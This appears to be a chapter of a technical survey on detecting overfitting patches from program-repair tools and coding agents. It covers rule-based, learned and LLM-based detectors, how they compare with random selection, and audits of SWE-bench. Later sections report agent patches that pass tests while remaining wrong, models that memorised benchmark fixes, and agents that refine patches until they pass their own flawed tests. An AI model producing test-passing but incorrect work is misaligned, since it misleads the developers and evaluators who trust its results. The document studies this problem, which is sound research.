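| D | `if year % 100 == 0 and year % 400 != 0: return 28` (blocked) | `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)` (allowed) |

The rules reject Patch C in both forms. They can't distinguish the correct Patch D from Patches A and B, because they are based only on the kind of edit and not on what the condition means.

The rules also block some correct fixes in real programs. AE had correctly repaired a PHP bug by deleting an obsolete check, but with the rules switched on, it produced a wrong patch instead. *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) also reports that the rules reject correct fixes. It still rates them among the most efficient automatic methods, because most of them need little more than string matching.

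Tan and colleagues added the rules to AE and SPR and ran both tools on 86 bugs. The number of bugs with a wrong patch fell only from 73 to 70 for AE and from 59 to 57 for SPR. The number with a correct patch went from 3 to 2 for AE and from 12 to 13 for SPR. When the rules blocked one wrong patch, the tool often found another. But the new patches tended to remove less code, and more of them changed the same line as the developers' fix. Simply forbidding deletion worked less well, because the tool could still skip code by inserting an early `return`.

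The rules can also filter finished patches. Of the 139 patches that Xiong and colleagues used to test PATCH-SIM, the rules rejected 27 of the 110 wrong ones and 1 of the 29 correct ones. PATCH-SIM had missed 14 of those 27, so the two methods together would have caught 76 wrong patches, compared with 62 for PATCH-SIM alone. In *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools*, adding the rules to a Java version of GenProg cut its plausible patches for 14 bugs from 67 to 29, but that count doesn't show how many of the 38 lost patches were wrong.

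### Hand-built features and a trained classifier

Unlike a rule, which rejects a patch for a single trait, a trained classifier can weigh many traits together, using weights learned from labeled patches. Ye, Gu and colleagues (2019) built such a classifier for Java, called ODS, in *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features*.

ODS describes each patch with 202 features. Of these, 150 record which operators, variables and statements appear in the changed code and in up to three statements on either side. Another 26 record common repair patterns, such as wrapping a statement in an `if`, and the last 26 describe the context, such as whether a similar variable is available nearby. A set of decision trees turns the features into a probability that the patch is overfitting.

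To get training data, Ye and colleagues started with 62,824 patches from 11 repair tools. They discarded 37,777 duplicates and 9,190 patches that failed the developers' tests. Tests generated from the developers' fixes then showed that 8,299 of the remaining patches were wrong. The other 7,558 passed, but the researchers didn't trust generated tests enough to call those patches correct, so they used 2,003 fixes written by developers as the correct examples.

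In the trained model, moving existing code, changing a single line and calling a different existing method all count in a patch's favor. Using global variables, changing constants and removing a whole `if` block count against it. These signals make some sense, because a correct fix often adjusts code that was nearly right, while a search for anything that passes the tests may delete a block or pick up an unrelated variable. For one charting bug, Nopol added a condition comparing the sizes of two global variables. PATCH-SIM accepted the patch, but ODS rejected it.

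Ye and colleagues tested ODS on 26 projects, each time leaving the project under test out of the training data. ODS rejected 70.0% of the wrong patches (its recall) and 19% of the correct ones (327 of 1,725). Of all the patches it rejected, 94.7% were wrong (its precision).

The precision is high partly because 83% of the patches in the test were wrong. If ODS made errors at the same rates on a set where half the patches were correct, its precision would be about 79%. ODS classified 71.9% of all the patches in the test correctly. Rejecting every patch would have been right 83% of the time, but useless as a filter.

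After about 10 hours of preparation and training, ODS took 13 seconds per patch on Xiong and colleagues' 139 patches, 138 times faster than PATCH-SIM. It caught 70 of the 110 wrong patches, including 30 that PATCH-SIM had missed, but also rejected 5 of the 29 correct ones. Together, the two methods caught 92 of the wrong patches.

ODS could score the February patches if they were translated into Java and written as changes to the condition. Patches A, B and D each edit one line and use no global variables, which would count in their favor. If Patch C removes the whole `if` block, that would count against it. ODS would therefore probably reject C, but it would have no good basis for preferring D to A or B. Changing the 400 in Patch D to 300 would make the function wrong for 2000 and 2100, though it would still pass the three tests. ODS would give both versions the same score because its features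 don't record which number the condition uses.

ODS also rejected three patches to a Java mathematics library that were identical to the developers' fixes. Each replaced a method call with another version of the same method, for example `solve(min, max)` with `solve(f, min, max)`, and none of the 202 features describes that change.

### Learned representations and similar tests

Hand-built features miss whatever their designers didn't anticipate. A neural network can instead turn code into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar pieces of code. The network learns this from a task that needs no labeled patches. The network code2vec learned from about 14 million Java methods, CC2Vec from 24,000 patches and developers' messages describing them, and BERT, an early language model, from ordinary text.

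Researchers can train a classifier on the embeddings of the buggy and patched code. It can learn patterns that nobody wrote down, but people can't easily tell which ones it uses. It can also classify a wrong patch as correct because the patch resembles past correct ones.

Tian and colleagues use embeddings differently. Their method, BATS, assumes that bugs with similar failing tests need similar fixes, and it requires no examples of wrong patches.

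1. BATS compares the failing test with tests that exposed earlier bugs and selects the most similar ones.
2. It looks up the developers' fixes for those earlier bugs and averages their embeddings.
3. It accepts the new patch if the patch is similar enough to that average.

For the charting bug with 22 failing tests, for example, BATS found similar tests for two earlier bugs, both of which the developers had fixed by checking for a missing object. It accepted a patch that added such a check and rejected the one that inserted `if (true) return;`.

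Tian and colleagues also tested the assumption directly. They grouped 1,120 failing tests into 40 clusters by similarity. In 33 of the clusters, the matching fixes were more similar to one another than to other fixes. But similar fixes often went with dissimilar tests, since the same small change can repair many different bugs.

BATS needs a similar earlier test to work, and for most bugs it couldn't find one. Tian and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen correct patch scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. BATS reached 56% on all 1,278 patches in their collection. It reached 72% when they required a close match between tests, but that left only 114 patches. BATS accepted 48 of the 57 correct patches in that group and rejected 29 of the 57 wrong ones.

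BATS can wrongly accept a patch that makes the usual kind of change but gets the details wrong. If the closest earlier bugs were date errors that developers had fixed by adding a condition, BATS might accept Patches A, B and D.

### Language models as judges

*Automatic Patch Correctness Assessment with Large Language Model* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method first called PatchZero and later LLM4PatchCorrect. It uses StarCoder-7B, an open language model for code, without further training. The prompt contains labeled patches from older repair tools, chosen for their similarity to the new patch, followed by the new patch itself. The method judges the patch correct if the model gives a higher probability to a word meaning "correct" than to one meaning "wrong".

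The prompt also includes the bug description, the failing tests, the test coverage, and execution traces of the buggy program. The model therefore has information about what the program should do as well as how the patch looks. Unlike anti-patterns and ODS, a model that learned the leap-year rule in training could use it to prefer Patch D to Patch B.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 1,179 patches from 22 repair tools, with no labeled patches from the tool under test. Average accuracy was 84.4%. StarCoder had trained on more than a trillion tokens of code, which may have included the fixed versions of some of these open-source programs, so it could have been recalling those fixes. The method is also likely to do poorly on project-specific requirements that aren't in the prompt. Newer models are far more capable, and engineers can give them a list of requirements to check, as in the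 Google study described earlier.

Another approach is to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on labeled patches. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *ComPass*, start from the observation that models for code can change their predictions when someone merely renames a variable. Their detector, ComPass, uses 18 rules that rewrite code without changing its behavior, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. It first trains BERT to give a snippet x and its rewritten version x⁺ similar embeddings, by minimizing

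L = −log[ exp(s(x, x⁺)) / (exp(s(x, x⁺)) + Σⱼ exp(s(x, xⱼ⁻))) ]

Here, s is the similarity of two embeddings, and the xⱼ⁻ are other snippets in the same training batch. The loss is small when x is much closer to its own rewritten version than to the other snippets. After this step, ComPass trains BERT and a small classifier together on labeled patches.

The training should make ComPass less sensitive to differences in style. It may do less to help ComPass detect small differences in meaning, because the other snippets in a batch are usually unrelated code. Telling two unrelated functions apart is much easier than telling Patch B from Patch D.

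On 2,274 patches, ComPass reached 88.4% accuracy, 87.5% precision and 88.7% recall. The best earlier detector in the comparison, APPT, reached 82.0% accuracy. GPT-3.5, prompted to judge the same patches, reached 62.1%, but its prompt defined the labels backwards. The model had to return a value called "is_overfitting", with 0 for an overfitting patch and 1 for a genuine fix. The result is therefore poor evidence of how well even older language models can judge patches.

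In one case, ComPass wrongly accepted a patch that added a check for a missing value, which is a common kind of fix. An earlier line already handled missing values, so the new code could never run.

### Does the representation matter?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness*, compared 15 ways of representing code, using 11 kinds of classifier and the same 2,274 patches. They randomly split the patches into five parts and tested the classifiers on each part in turn after training them on other patches. The table gives the best result for each type of representation and for the best combination.

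| Representation | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built features from ODS | 75.9% | 74.5% | 76.6% |
| Weighted word counts | 80.4% | 78.1% | 83.2% |
| Code as a sequence of tokens | 82.5% | 79.0% | 87.3% |
| Syntax tree | 82.9% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Graph of structure, execution order and data flow | 83.7% | 81.0% | 87.1% |
| Word counts and token sequence combined | 85.4% | 84.0% | 88.8% |

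Graphs did best among the single representations, but the margins were small. The gap between the token sequence and the syntax tree was about ten patches. Combining three or four representations was no better than combining the best two.

The word counts did surprisingly well, with four patches in five classified correctly. They record which words appear in the code, with less weight for common ones, and ignore word order, so `a - b` and `b - a` have the same counts. Many of the labels must therefore be predictable from the code's vocabulary alone.

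### Recognizing the author instead of the error

One possible reason is that recognizing who wrote a patch helps to classify it in this dataset. Repair tools had produced few correct patches, so the researchers added developers' fixes to balance the set. Developers wrote 965 of the 1,169 correct patches, and repair tools wrote all 1,105 wrong ones. A rule that labeled every developer's patch correct and every tool's patch wrong would be right for 2,070 of the 2,274 patches, or 91%, which is better than ComPass and every model in the comparison.

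Developers' fixes can differ visibly from those of repair tools, for instance by changing more lines, so the classifiers may be able to tell them apart without being given the author's name. In ODS's main training set, developers wrote all of the correct patches and tools wrote all of the wrong ones.

A fairer test uses only patches written by tools. On Xiong and colleagues' patches, the syntax-tree model from the 2026 comparison was 80% accurate, about the same as rejecting every patch would be. Its precision and recall imply that it kept only about a third of the correct patches. ComPass did better on patches from the same collection, with 88% accuracy and 90% recall, so it must have learned more than how to recognize developers' patches.

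Even a classifier trained on patches from many tools learns what those tools' mistakes look like, and a new tool may make different ones. Ye and colleagues checked this by training ODS on patches from 18 repair tools and testing it on patches from a nineteenth. Recall averaged 81%, compared with 95% when they mixed patches from all 19 tools and split them at random. ODS caught only 18 of 56 wrong patches from SequenceR, a neural network trained on human fixes, and 18 of 45 from SimFix, which adapts similar code from the same project. Both tools imitate code that people wrote, which may be why their mistakes were harder to recognize.

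Random splits put some of each tool's patches in the training data, which hides the difficulty detectors have with patches from a new tool. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a test that trains on 90% of the patches assumes that someone has already labeled about 90% of the new tool's output by hand. Detectors may have the same difficulty with patches from language models, and later studies have measured how they do on newer kinds of patches.

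### Near-duplicates in training and test data

Random splits can also put nearly the same patch in both the training and the test data. Suppose 40% of the test patches have a close copy in the training data, and the classifier gets all of those right by matching them to the copy. If it gets 70% of the others right, its measured accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%, which overstates how well it would do on patches without a copy.

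Such copies are common because several tools often find the same edit for the same bug, which is why more than half of the patches Ye and colleagues collected were duplicates. Separate bugs can also have identical fixes, as two bugs in the Closure compiler do. Both 2026 studies removed patches that were identical apart from spaces and comments, but that filter keeps a patch that differs from another only in a variable name or the order of two conditions.

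Training on developers' fixes makes the problem worse, because a correct patch from a repair tool is often nearly the same as the developers' fix for that bug. If that fix is in the training data with the label "correct", the classifier can classify the tool's patch correctly by its resemblance to the fix. This doesn't help a user with an unfixed bug, because there is no such fix to train on.

Keeping all patches for the same bug together, in either the training or the test data, prevents this kind of matching. Keeping whole projects together is stricter. With random splits, ODS was 93.7% accurate on its main data set, compared with 71.9% on projects it had not trained on. Projects also differ in coding style and the complexity of their fixes, so near-duplicates probably explain only part of that gap.

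## Whether the detectors save anyone work

A detector saves work if it reduces the number of wrong patches a developer reads before finding a correct one. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because the benefit also depends on how rare correct patches are, how many patches the developer has to read for each bug, and how often the detector discards the only correct one.

### When correct patches are rare

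PraPR is a Java repair tool that makes one-line changes directly to compiled code. It doesn't need to recompile the program for each patch, so it can try every patch in its search space instead of stopping at the first plausible one. *A Large-Scale Empirical Review of Patch Correctness Checking Approaches* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that PraPR tried all 3,704 patches for one charting bug in 149 seconds. The study's earlier version, *Attention* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), reports that PraPR produced 1,988 plausible patches for bugs in Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs, and that only 83 were correct.

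A detector that correctly classifies 80% of the correct patches and 80% of the wrong ones would keep about 66 of the 83 correct patches and 381 of the 1,905 wrong ones, so only about 15% of the patches it kept would be correct. On a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong patches, 80% of the patches it kept would be correct. Many earlier evaluations used sets much closer to that balance.

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on these patches. The table covers the 1,311 patches for the older version of Defects4J, of which 47 (3.6%) were correct. Some detectors couldn't run on every patch, or had been trained on some of them.

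| Detector | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches kept | Correct share of the patches kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 97% | 5 of 47 | 11% |
| CapGen | 97% | 5 of 47 | 11% |
| ssFix | 97% | 4 of 47 | 9% |
| Classifier on BERT embeddings | 78% | 27 of 42 | 11% |
| ODS | 82% | 14 of 46 | 6% |
| Anti-patterns | 14% | 37 of 47 | 3% |
| Opad with EvoSuite tests | 12% | 47 of 47 | 4% |
| Opad with Randoop tests | 19% | 35 of 47 | 3% |
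| PATCH-SIM | 43% | 7 of 10 | 2% |

S3, CapGen and ssFix score a patch by how closely it resembles the original code. The researchers kept each tool's 47 top-scoring patches because the set contained 47 correct ones, a number that a real user wouldn't know. Among the patches that the anti-pattern rules kept, the share that were correct was slightly lower than in the full set, so the rules were no better than discarding patches at random.

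ODS had trouble with PraPR's small edits. For one bug, PraPR produced 103 plausible patches. ODS kept 23 of them, of which two were correct. Eleven of the 23 only replaced one method call with another, a change that most of ODS's features don't capture.

PATCH-SIM had kept all 29 correct patches in its first evaluation. The ten correct patches here are too few to measure how much worse it did, but it also did worse on larger samples. On patches from 21 other repair tools, it kept 186 of 237 correct patches and rejected 249 of 641 wrong ones. It also rejected 65 of 175 developers' fixes (37%), compared with 8% in the original study.

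The ninth detector only ranks patches. It orders them by naturalness, the probability that a language model assigns to the code, with the most probable first. For bugs with both correct and wrong patches, which had 10.7 patches on average, it placed the first correct one at about position 4.7 on average. S3, CapGen and ssFix placed it between 6.8 and 8.2. A random order would place it no later than about 5.8 on average, so these three did worse than chance.

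### Picking patches at random

Petke, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *The Patch Overfitting Problem in Automated Program Repair*, proposed random selection as the standard for a detector to beat. Suppose a bug has N plausible patches, K of them correct, and a developer reads n of them in random order. The chance of meeting at least one correct patch is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all n patches are wrong.

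If two of five patches are correct, a developer who reads two at random could pick any of C(5, 2) = 10 pairs. Of these, C(3, 2) = 3 contain only wrong patches, so the chance of finding at least one correct patch is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. Reading a third patch raises the chance to 90%, and reading a fourth makes it certain.

The baseline is hard to beat because most lists are short. Petke and colleagues ran ten repair tools on Defects4J and found that a tool produced a median of two plausible patches per bug. They conclude that overfitting may be less of a problem in practice than researchers had thought. That is reasonable for a typical bug, where a developer can read both patches and either find a correct one or learn that neither is correct. But the mean after three hours was 6.7 distinct patches, so some lists are much longer than two.

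### Detectors against random selection

Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, compared detectors with this baseline. They looked for sets of patches in which every repair tool had the same time limit and the same computing environment, so that the mix of correct and wrong patches would resemble what a user gets. They found two:

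- 819 patches for 92 bugs from the ten tools that Petke and colleagues ran for eight hours, with 129 correct
- 170 patches for 50 bugs from RepairLLaMA, the language model trained for repair, with 63 correct.

They chose six detectors but dropped one, MIPI, from the comparison because it crashed on more than half of the larger set. The other five were Invalidator, LLM4PatchCorrect, a trained classifier from Tian and colleagues, a detector based on naturalness, and FIXCHECK, which runs the patched program.

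Rejecting every patch in the larger set would have been right 84% of the time, while the best detector, LLM4PatchCorrect, managed 80%. Williams and colleagues therefore also used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. If a detector keeps a correct and b wrong patches, and rejects c correct and d wrong ones, the coefficient is

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

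LLM4PatchCorrect scored 0.30, Invalidator 0.21 and FIXCHECK 0.13, while the other two detectors scored close to zero. On RepairLLaMA's patches, no detector was significantly better than guessing by this measure.

The two best detectors had opposite weaknesses. LLM4PatchCorrect rejected 87% of the wrong patches but kept only 45% of the correct ones. Invalidator kept 92% of the correct patches but rejected only 35% of the wrong ones. It was also slower, taking about three minutes per patch compared with eight seconds for LLM4PatchCorrect.

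Williams and colleagues suggest combining execution-based detectors, which run the program, with learned detectors, which are trained on labeled patches. A simple combination probably wouldn't help much, because requiring both kinds to accept a patch would give roughly the same results as using the learned detectors alone. The learned detectors already rejected most of the wrong patches that the execution-based ones caught, and the execution-based detectors kept nearly all the correct patches that the learned ones kept.

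Williams and colleagues measured effort on the 45 bugs in the larger set that had at least one correct patch. They counted how many patches a developer would have to read with each detector, and how many random picks would give a 95% chance of finding a correct one. Random selection did at least as well as the detector for 71% to 96% of the bugs. The last column of the table leaves out 16 bugs for which every patch was correct.

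| Method | Mean patches to read | Random selection at least as good, of 45 bugs | Same, of the 29 bugs with both kinds of patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 8.5 | 32 (71%) | 16 (55%) |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | 10.4 | 34 (76%) | 18 (62%) |
| Invalidator | 8.6 | 37 (82%) | 21 (72%) |
| Tian and colleagues' classifier | 11.3 | 38 (84%) | 22 (76%) |
| FIXCHECK | 11.3 | 43 (96%) | 27 (93%) |
| Random selection (95%) | 9.0 | | |

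The means assume that a developer reads every patch for a bug if the detector has rejected all the correct ones. LLM4PatchCorrect rejected all the correct patches for 21 of the 45 bugs, and Tian and colleagues' classifier did so for 29, which is the main reason these two detectors did badly. The median was 3 patches for random selection and for every detector except Tian and colleagues' classifier, whose median was 4. On RepairLLaMA's patches, the medians were all 2 or 2.5.

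Eight hours is a long time to run a repair tool, so Williams and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the patches each tool generated in its first hour. Random selection then did at least as well as the detectors for 64% to 97% of the 39 remaining bugs.

### What the comparison leaves out

The headline range of 71% to 96% makes the detectors look somewhat worse than they are because it counts ties as wins for random selection. For 16 of the bugs, every patch is correct, so no detector can do better than a tie. Without those bugs, the range is 55% to 93%.

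The scoring also favors random selection. Williams and colleagues assume that a developer reads every wrong patch the detector kept before reaching a correct one, but they don't make this worst-case assumption for random selection. One charting bug had 8 correct patches and 21 wrong ones. Random selection scores 8 on it, because eight picks give a 95% chance of finding a correct patch. A detector that kept all 29 would leave the developer with the same patches to choose from, but it would score 22. Invalidator scored 22 on this bug. A fairer test would have the developer read the kept patches in random order and then, if necessary, the rejected ones.

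I expect that change to help Invalidator and FIXCHECK most, because they keep most correct patches. It would do little for detectors that reject every correct patch for a bug.

The detectors helped most on some of the longest lists of patches. For one mathematics bug with 1 correct patch and 47 wrong ones, Invalidator kept only the correct patch, while random selection needed 46 picks. For another, with 3 correct and 97 wrong, Invalidator left 68 patches to read, more than the 63 picks random selection needed. A developer can't tell in advance which case a new bug will resemble.

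The biggest limit is that the patches came from a narrow range of tools and bugs. Ten of the eleven repair tools were traditional, the eleventh was a fine-tuned model, and none was a coding agent. All the bugs came from Java projects in Defects4J. LLM4PatchCorrect also relies on StarCoder-7B, so its results are weak evidence about newer models.

Both ways of counting assume that a developer recognizes a correct patch when reading it. The professional developers in Le and colleagues' study often disagreed, even when they could see the reference patch.

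### A filter built to keep correct patches

In *Enhancing APR with PRISM*, Song and Oh (2025) designed a detector to avoid rejecting correct patches. PRISM analyzes the buggy and patched code without running it and records how the patch changes the program's possible behavior. Its 66 features include whether the patch adds or removes a crash on a missing object, and whether it makes a function always return the same value, as Patch C does to the February function. A learning algorithm then searches for a logical formula over these features that keeps at least 90% of the correct patches in the training data and rejects as many wrong ones as possible.

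Two patches show why behavior matters more than the form of the edit. Each reverses a check for a missing object, from "is not missing" to "is missing". In one charting method, this is the right fix, because the method had been returning early whenever its data was present. In another, the reversed check makes the program use an object only when it is missing, which causes a crash. ODS rejected both patches, which meant losing the only correct patch that the repair tool TBar found for the first bug.

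Song and Oh applied several detectors to the ranked patches from ten repair tools. The table counts pairs of a tool and a bug, so the same bug can appear more than once. The last column is the total number of patches, across pairs, that a developer would read to reach the first correct one. It leaves out pairs with no correct patch remaining.

| Filter | First patch is correct | Any patch is correct | Patches read to reach the first correct one |
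|---|---|---|---|
| None | 176 | 213 | 609 |
| PATCH-SIM | 127 | 156 | 490 |
| ODS | 58 | 69 | 100 |
| Shibboleth | 152 | 213 | 555 |
| Hand-written rules | 174 | 200 | 286 |
| PRISM | 185 | 213 | 537 |

PATCH-SIM cut the number of correct first patches from 176 to 127, while PRISM raised it to 185. PATCH-SIM and ODS also reduced the total number of patches to read, but those totals are misleading because they exclude every pair whose correct patches were all rejected. Shibboleth reorders patches instead of removing them, so it loses no correct patches, but it moved some of them down the list.

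This test used ODS's default threshold, and a more lenient one might have lost fewer fixes. Song and Oh varied the thresholds in a separate experiment on 1,829 labeled patches. When the detectors kept the same share of correct patches, PRISM nearly always rejected more wrong ones than the others did.

PRISM's benefit was small. Without it, the first patch was correct for 176 of the 213 pairs, and PRISM raised that number by 9, out of a possible 37. It saved 72 readings, about one for every three pairs, and 46 of those were for TBar. Song and Oh chose the 90% setting because it removed the most wrong patches without reducing the number of bugs fixed. If they made that choice using these same bugs, the result is somewhat optimistic. Williams and colleagues did not include PRISM in their comparison.

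The hand-written rules, which Song and Oh based on PRISM's learned formula, cut the total reading by more than half but discarded every correct patch for 13 pairs. A team with many bugs and little time for review might accept that loss, although part of the reduction comes from the lost pairs.

### Bugs with no correct patch

Both studies leave out bugs for which the repair tools found no correct patch when they count the patches a developer reads. Williams and colleagues' larger set had 47 such bugs out of 92. With random selection, a developer has to read every patch for such a bug to learn that none is correct. A perfect detector would reject them all and save that reading, about three patches per bug.

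When an existing detector rejects every patch for a bug, that is only weak evidence that no fix exists. LLM4PatchCorrect rejected every correct patch for nearly half of the bugs that had one, so a developer who trusted it would have discarded those fixes without reading them.

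## Patches written by language-model agents

A coding agent usually starts from a written description of a problem. It reads the repository, edits files and runs commands, and often writes its own tests. GenProg searched for edits that would pass tests it already had, but an agent may never see the tests used to evaluate its patch. Its wrong patches tend to come from misreading the problem or solving only part of it, and many of them still pass the tests. Researchers have measured how often this happens for particular models, most of which have since been replaced.

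### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An issue is a bug report or a request for a change. For each one, the benchmark's creators also collected the developers' fix and the tests that came with it. Scoring works like this:

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It doesn't receive the developers' fix or the new tests.
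2. The agent edits the code and submits a patch.
3. The scoring software adds the developers' new tests to the patched program and runs the test files that the developers had changed.
4. The patch counts as resolving the issue if the tests that used to fail now pass and the regression tests in those files still pass.

Researchers often use one of two smaller versions of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has 500. OpenAI selected the Verified tasks in 2024 after software engineers checked that the issues were clear and the tests were fair.

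Unless the agent met them in training, these are held-out tests, so they should be harder to overfit than the tests GenProg used.

### Comparing accepted patches with the developers' fix

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, audited 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from the agents CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

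They first ran all of each project's tests, including the test files that SWE-bench skips because the developers hadn't changed them. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' fix passed. Correcting for this lowered the three agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then used a differential testing tool called PatchDiff to look for differences from the developers' fixes that the projects' own tests had missed. PatchDiff finds functions that lead to the changed code and prompts GPT-4o mini to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch and discards those that give inconsistent results. PatchDiff found differences for 260 of the 877 patches, or 30%. They could try two existing test generators on 133 patches. PatchDiff found differences for 56 of these, while the other two tools found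 none, mostly because they couldn't produce working tests for these projects.

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51, usually because the issue didn't make clear which behavior was right. One issue, for example, was a request to fix a crash in a plotting library when users saved a figure to a file. The issue didn't mention reloading, but a reloaded figure lost its link to the drawing area with the agent's patch and kept it with the library developers' fix.

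If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Another 23 failed the projects' tests even though PatchDiff found no difference, which makes about 97 wrong patches, or 11% of the 877. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%.

One of the wrong patches resembles GenProg's removal of the security check in libtiff. SymPy, a mathematics library, has a check that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. When users switched off automatic evaluation, the check also rejected ordinary points. The developers corrected the check, but CodeStory's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

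This kind of functionality deletion was no longer typical, though. Of the 77 inspected patches, 36 differed from the developers' patches because the agent had made the same change in a different way, 21 because it had added something, such as handling for an extra case, and only 4 because it had left something out. Extra changes can make a program more robust, but they caused 8 of the 22 errors.

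### Misread results and stronger tests

The software that runs the tests can also be at fault, as when GenProg's harness misread PHP's results. SWE-bench's scoring software runs the tests and uses a short parser for each project to read the results from a text log. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that the parsers often misread the log. For example, the web framework Django prints some results over two lines, with the test's name on the first and a description followed by "ok" on the second. The parser recorded the description as the name, so one task's list of required tests included an entry called "Regression for #9362".

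Such errors affected the lists of required tests for more than half of the tasks in both Lite and Verified. With a corrected parser, 64 patches that had passed on Lite and 79 that had passed on Verified turned out to be wrong.

UTBoost also uses GPT-4o to write extra tests. In one task, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values. The original test had values missing from both x and y. A patch from an IBM agent dropped the missing values from each list separately, then raised an error if the lists had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one in which only x had a missing value.

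Together, the new tests and the corrected parser exposed 176 wrong patches on Lite and 169 on Verified, all from agents on the leaderboards in December 2024. The effect on scores was small, with the top agent on Verified falling from 55% to 53.6%.

In a more intensive search, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 to write tests for the code that each developer's fix affects. GPT-5 then wrote deliberately faulty versions of the fix and, whenever one passed all the tests so far, added a test to catch it. Repair tools can accidentally produce similar faulty patches that pass the tests.

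Of 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (20%) failed the new ones. The leading entry, the TRAE agent running ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the share of patches that appear wrong depends heavily on how thorough the tests are.

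The researchers checked the new tests by hand and found that, for 53 of the 500 tasks, some were too strict because they required details of the developers' fix. They corrected those tests. Excluding all the new tests for these 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15%.

The 20% may include patches that other reviewers would accept. One Django issue involved changing how Django passes a database password to another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, and 25 agent patches don't, so they fail if the password is a number. Whether those patches are wrong depends on whether Django is supposed to accept numeric passwords, which the original tests never use. PatchDiff's auditors had a category for undecided cases, but SWE-ABS counts every failure as an error. The two studies also covered different agents, so the rise from 11% to 20% doesn't show that newer agents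 write worse patches.

The researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. They classified 47 as having faulty logic and 35 as handling the main case but missing others, as Patch A for the February function does.

### Tests that reject valid fixes

A test can also fail a correct patch. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench that it had helped create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with, but those 82 tasks alone are about 16% of the benchmark.

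The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention. A patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the task description didn't mention. One of these tasks came from a change that fixed three bugs, and its description covers only one of them although its tests check all three.

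These tests were reasonable for their original purpose. The developers wrote them to check their own change and had no reason to allow for someone else's.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. The projects are public, and their code and release notes end up in training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the tasks, and each could reproduce the developers' fix or specific details of the issue for some of them. For one task, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact lines that Django's developers had added when given the task's number and a few words of the issue.

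Memorized answers help most when the tests are too strict. The tests for one Django task require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, along with the remark that "hidden tests will check new behavior". A model that hadn't memorized the name could write a good fix and still fail, so a pass on such a task may show little except that the model has seen the answer.

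OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Investigator agents found 200 broken tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment, and a separate group of engineers found 249. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they would have missed faults in the rest.

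Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that were too weak. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all the benchmark's tasks. Weak tests raise a model's score by accepting wrong patches, while overly strict tests lower it by rejecting correct ones. These errors can offset each other in the total score, but they affect different bugs, so the individual patches are still misjudged.

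### Tests that agents write for themselves

Agents can't run SWE-bench's scoring tests, so many of them generate tests from the issue. Wu and colleagues describe how Agentless, a system that follows a fixed series of steps, writes tests that reproduce the issue and uses them to help choose a patch. A patch can overfit these tests just as GenProg's patches overfitted the developers' tests.

Suppose an issue reports that February 1900 should have 28 days, and an agent wrongly believes that century years are never leap years. The agent writes Patch B and two tests, which expect February to have 28 days in both 1900 and 2000, and the patch passes both. If the agent had started with the correct Patch D, its test for 2000 would have failed, and it might have changed the patch to Patch B. Repeatedly refining a patch until it passes the agent's own tests can therefore leave the same error in both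 the patch and the tests.

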